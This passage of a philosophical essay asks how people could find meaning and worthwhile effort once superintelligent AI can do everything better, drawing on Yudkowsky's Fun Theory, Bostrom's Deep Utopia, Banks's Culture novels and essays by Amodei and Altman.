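Yudkowsky would rather have machines take over the drudgery and leave people challenges worth having. He developed this idea in *Fun Theory*, a series of blog posts written mostly in December 2008 and January 2009. He points out that making a computer game easier doesn't always improve it. If programmers kept making it easier, players would eventually just stare at a victory screen.

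An AI that leaves people something to do might still steer their lives too closely. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250 and leaves. He seems to have earned 99.975% of the money. But if he were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the whole million. Unless he would earn more than $1,000,000 by himself, his work makes no difference to how much he ends up with.

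Now suppose the AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does, and he earns the same $999,750 on top. He has received 4,000 times as much help, but every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI interferes less with his life. If this is right, a society can be very generous without making effort pointless, as long as people's own work still changes what happens to them. Even a guaranteed minimum need not do much harm if it is low enough, because people who could never starve would still get anything above it through their own efforts.

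Yudkowsky's solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then stop meddling. He compares these rules to gravity. Pilots fly by learning how gravity works, not by praying to it to spare their aeroplanes. If the rules were stable, simple and the same for everyone, people could plan their own futures.

But a sufficiently intelligent AI could foresee what each person would do under any set of rules, so by choosing the rules it might be choosing how their lives go. Yudkowsky thinks people could reasonably prefer an AI that decides without predicting their futures in such detail. Oddly, how far a person runs their own life would then depend partly on what the AI was calculating when it helped them. One of his readers proposed a simpler test, under which a person's earnings are their own doing if the AI would have given them the same help had they worked more or less hard.

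Yudkowsky says an AI should not leave diseases uncured so that doctors have a challenge. He imagines someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning and making friends along the way, when an alien offers to sell her one for thirty dollars. He says she should take it, because even one patient's suffering matters more than the pleasure of solving the problem.

This leaves little for people who want their striving to be useful. The most worthwhile goals are often those where somebody suffers until they are reached, and an AI should pursue these first. It could leave people the problems that hurt nobody while unsolved, such as conjectures about prime numbers. In 2026, however, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of maths problems while many cancers still had no cure. That is close to the opposite of the order this proposal would recommend, although maths may eventually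 help with medicine, and no company has a duty to keep mathematicians happy.

Bostrom tells Bi that people with very long lives might want to save some mysteries for later, like the last bottles of a good champagne. A machine could store the answers and reveal them only when someone asked. But thousands of mathematicians share each mystery, and any one of them can end it for everyone by asking for the answer.

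### The Culture and its Minds

The best-known fictional version of a world like this is the Culture, which the novelist Iain M. Banks introduced in *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, say that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all declared themselves readers of Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture, and its people are healthy, beautiful and free to do as they like. Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within except "the urge not to feel useless". So it sends people to help less advanced civilisations, and sometimes to interfere in their politics.

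In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't work, because the Minds could do the good deeds better and faster. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children are "just along for the ride". *The Culture novels as a dystopia* makes the same criticism of the Culture's secret agents, since the Minds could build artificial agents that would outperform any of the human characters. Yudkowsky adds that people who live to rescue others will eventually have no one left to rescue, so good deeds elsewhere can't justify life in the Culture for ever if it isn't worth living for itself.

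His remedy is to keep superintelligences out of people's way, or else give people different emotions. He prefers that people stay the main characters and become more intelligent themselves, at a pace that suits them. One reader objected that somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. Preventing this would mean holding her back because others weren't ready for her, which is awkward in a free society.

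Yudkowsky may also exaggerate how much people want to be main characters, an idea taken from fiction. Most people today have no influence on the fate of civilisation, and many live happily with this. A village football coach can do without being the hero of history as long as his players turn up for him and not for a machine, so keeping the Minds out of village football would probably be enough for him.

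### Changing what people want

Technology might instead remove the wish to strive. Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable in a solved world, so a man who felt useless could have that feeling removed. He could also make himself love a pointless task. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character called Peer, who lives inside a computer, gives himself a passion for carving table legs and happily makes hundreds of thousands of them.

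Before removing the wish to strive, people would have to know whether it is more like thirst or more like a craving for cigarettes. A drug that stopped a woman from feeling thirsty would remove her desire for water without satisfying it, which would be disastrous if she still needed water. But a drug that removed a smoker's craving for cigarettes would help the smoker.

On the survival reading, the wish to strive resembles a craving for food once food is free. On the psychological reading, deleting the wish is harmless if people still get pleasure, structure and a sense of competence from something else. On the unconditional reading, deleting it removes the pain of losing striving but not the loss itself. Peer's method would do better because he really does work at his carving, though the work probably becomes too easy after the first few thousand table legs.

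The conditional reading allows two views of a drug that removes a man's longing to be useful in a world where nobody needs help. If nothing is missing from his life, he is suffering over nothing, and giving him the drug would be like treating phantom limb pain. If helping is like friendship, he lacks something valuable, and the drug would only stop him from missing it, as a drug might stop a lonely man from missing friends.

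How people feel about the drug before taking it is better evidence than how they feel afterward, because the drug would change the feelings they use to judge it. Someone who works only because his father shamed him for resting might be delighted to lose the compulsion, but a mathematician who loves the struggle might be as horrified as a parent offered a pill to stop loving her child. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises changing people's surroundings before their minds, and making small changes to minds before large ones. This seems wise, because people can still complain if a change to their surroundings turns out to be a mistake.

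Creating new people who never minded being useless would take nothing away from anyone. Parents already do something similar when they influence how much their children care about work. But even if the new people were perfectly content, their lives might still lack something good.

### Accepting the loss

Perhaps people would lose something and still be much better off. Bostrom thinks life in deep utopia could be full of intense pleasure and "heartrending beauty". Machines could give people the taste of a great critic, or tastes as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a tree frog's. If people ran out of art, they could learn to notice finer differences. Quieter pleasures might never run out. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom says the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

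Someone could enjoy all this and still think her life had no meaning. Metz's theory supports this view, since she produces nothing of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and argues that utopia would give people better opportunities for this than our world does. He also offers his own theory of "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a life has meaning if it has a purpose that takes up much of it and matters for reasons beyond the person's everyday concerns. A monk who spends his life contemplating God could have such a purpose without producing anything.

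Bostrom's answer works better for some virtues than for others. People in utopia could love music, truth and each other at least as well as we do. But we would doubt that someone loved justice if they had never had to do anything for it, and courage requires something to fear. If a meaningful life requires those virtues, the people of deep utopia might have them only as dispositions that are never tested.

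Hammerton complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a loss of meaning, so nobody can tell whether they would make up for it. Alexander makes the loss look smaller by pointing out that most people today aren't transforming society or making a unique contribution. They are "just sort of getting by", and could do the same in utopia with more bliss. His point holds for grand achievements, but people who are just getting by usually have a child, a customer or a colleague who relies on them.

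### What Amodei and Altman expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project even if it had no economic value. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says society must stop tying people's self-worth to the economic value they produce, but might handle this change badly.

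In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them. He also thinks people will keep caring much more about other people than about machines.

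Amodei is right that people can find an activity meaningful without being the best at it, as millions of chess players show. But people can also be needed without being the best. Hospitals need nurses of average ability because there aren't enough brilliant ones, and capable machines would end that shortage. Amodei's examples of long, difficult projects would satisfy someone who values striving for its own sake, but not a nurse who wants her patients to need her.

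Altman's farmer would immediately understand a dentist's job, though he might laugh at a brand consultant's. Many modern jobs still meet needs he would recognise, so we haven't yet tried relying on fake jobs. If future jobs feel important only because people mistakenly think they are useful, those people resemble Suits's Strivers and Seekers, who had forgotten that they were playing games. Altman's point about people caring for others is more promising, because it could give them something to do for each other that isn't fake.

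### Letting people choose

A retired man who is happy watching films needs none of these arrangements, while a mathematician who misses having an unsolved problem to work on might want several. Alexander suggests an "archipelago" of utopias with different amounts of difficulty, so that people could live in whichever suited them or move between them. This would also help people find out what they value, by letting them compare ways of living that few people today can compare. The gardener could spend a year somewhere with free tomatoes, a year growing them for fun, and a year in a village that had agreed to eat only what its members grew.

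Some choices would conflict. A mathematician can't keep a problem open if someone on the next island publishes the answer. People would also have to decide which islands to allow, and whether parents could raise children on the harder ones. Alexander points out that such questions would keep politics going, and politics might give some people the purpose they were looking for.

Making difficulty optional also has a drawback for the people who choose it. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that if people can bypass a challenge, it feels less real to them even when they always refuse. This can't be true of every challenge, since people are still proud of walking up Snowdon even though a railway goes to the top. But being needed does depend on there being no easy alternative. If a gardener's neighbours can have tomatoes delivered in a minute, they don't need hers, even if they choose not to order any.

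The village could make leaving harder by having its members sign a promise to stay for ten years without deliveries. In a bad winter their hunger would feel real enough, but they would still know they had arranged it and could have arranged something else. The gardener would have a need she hadn't chosen only if somebody kept food from her against her will, and she would be right to demand that food.
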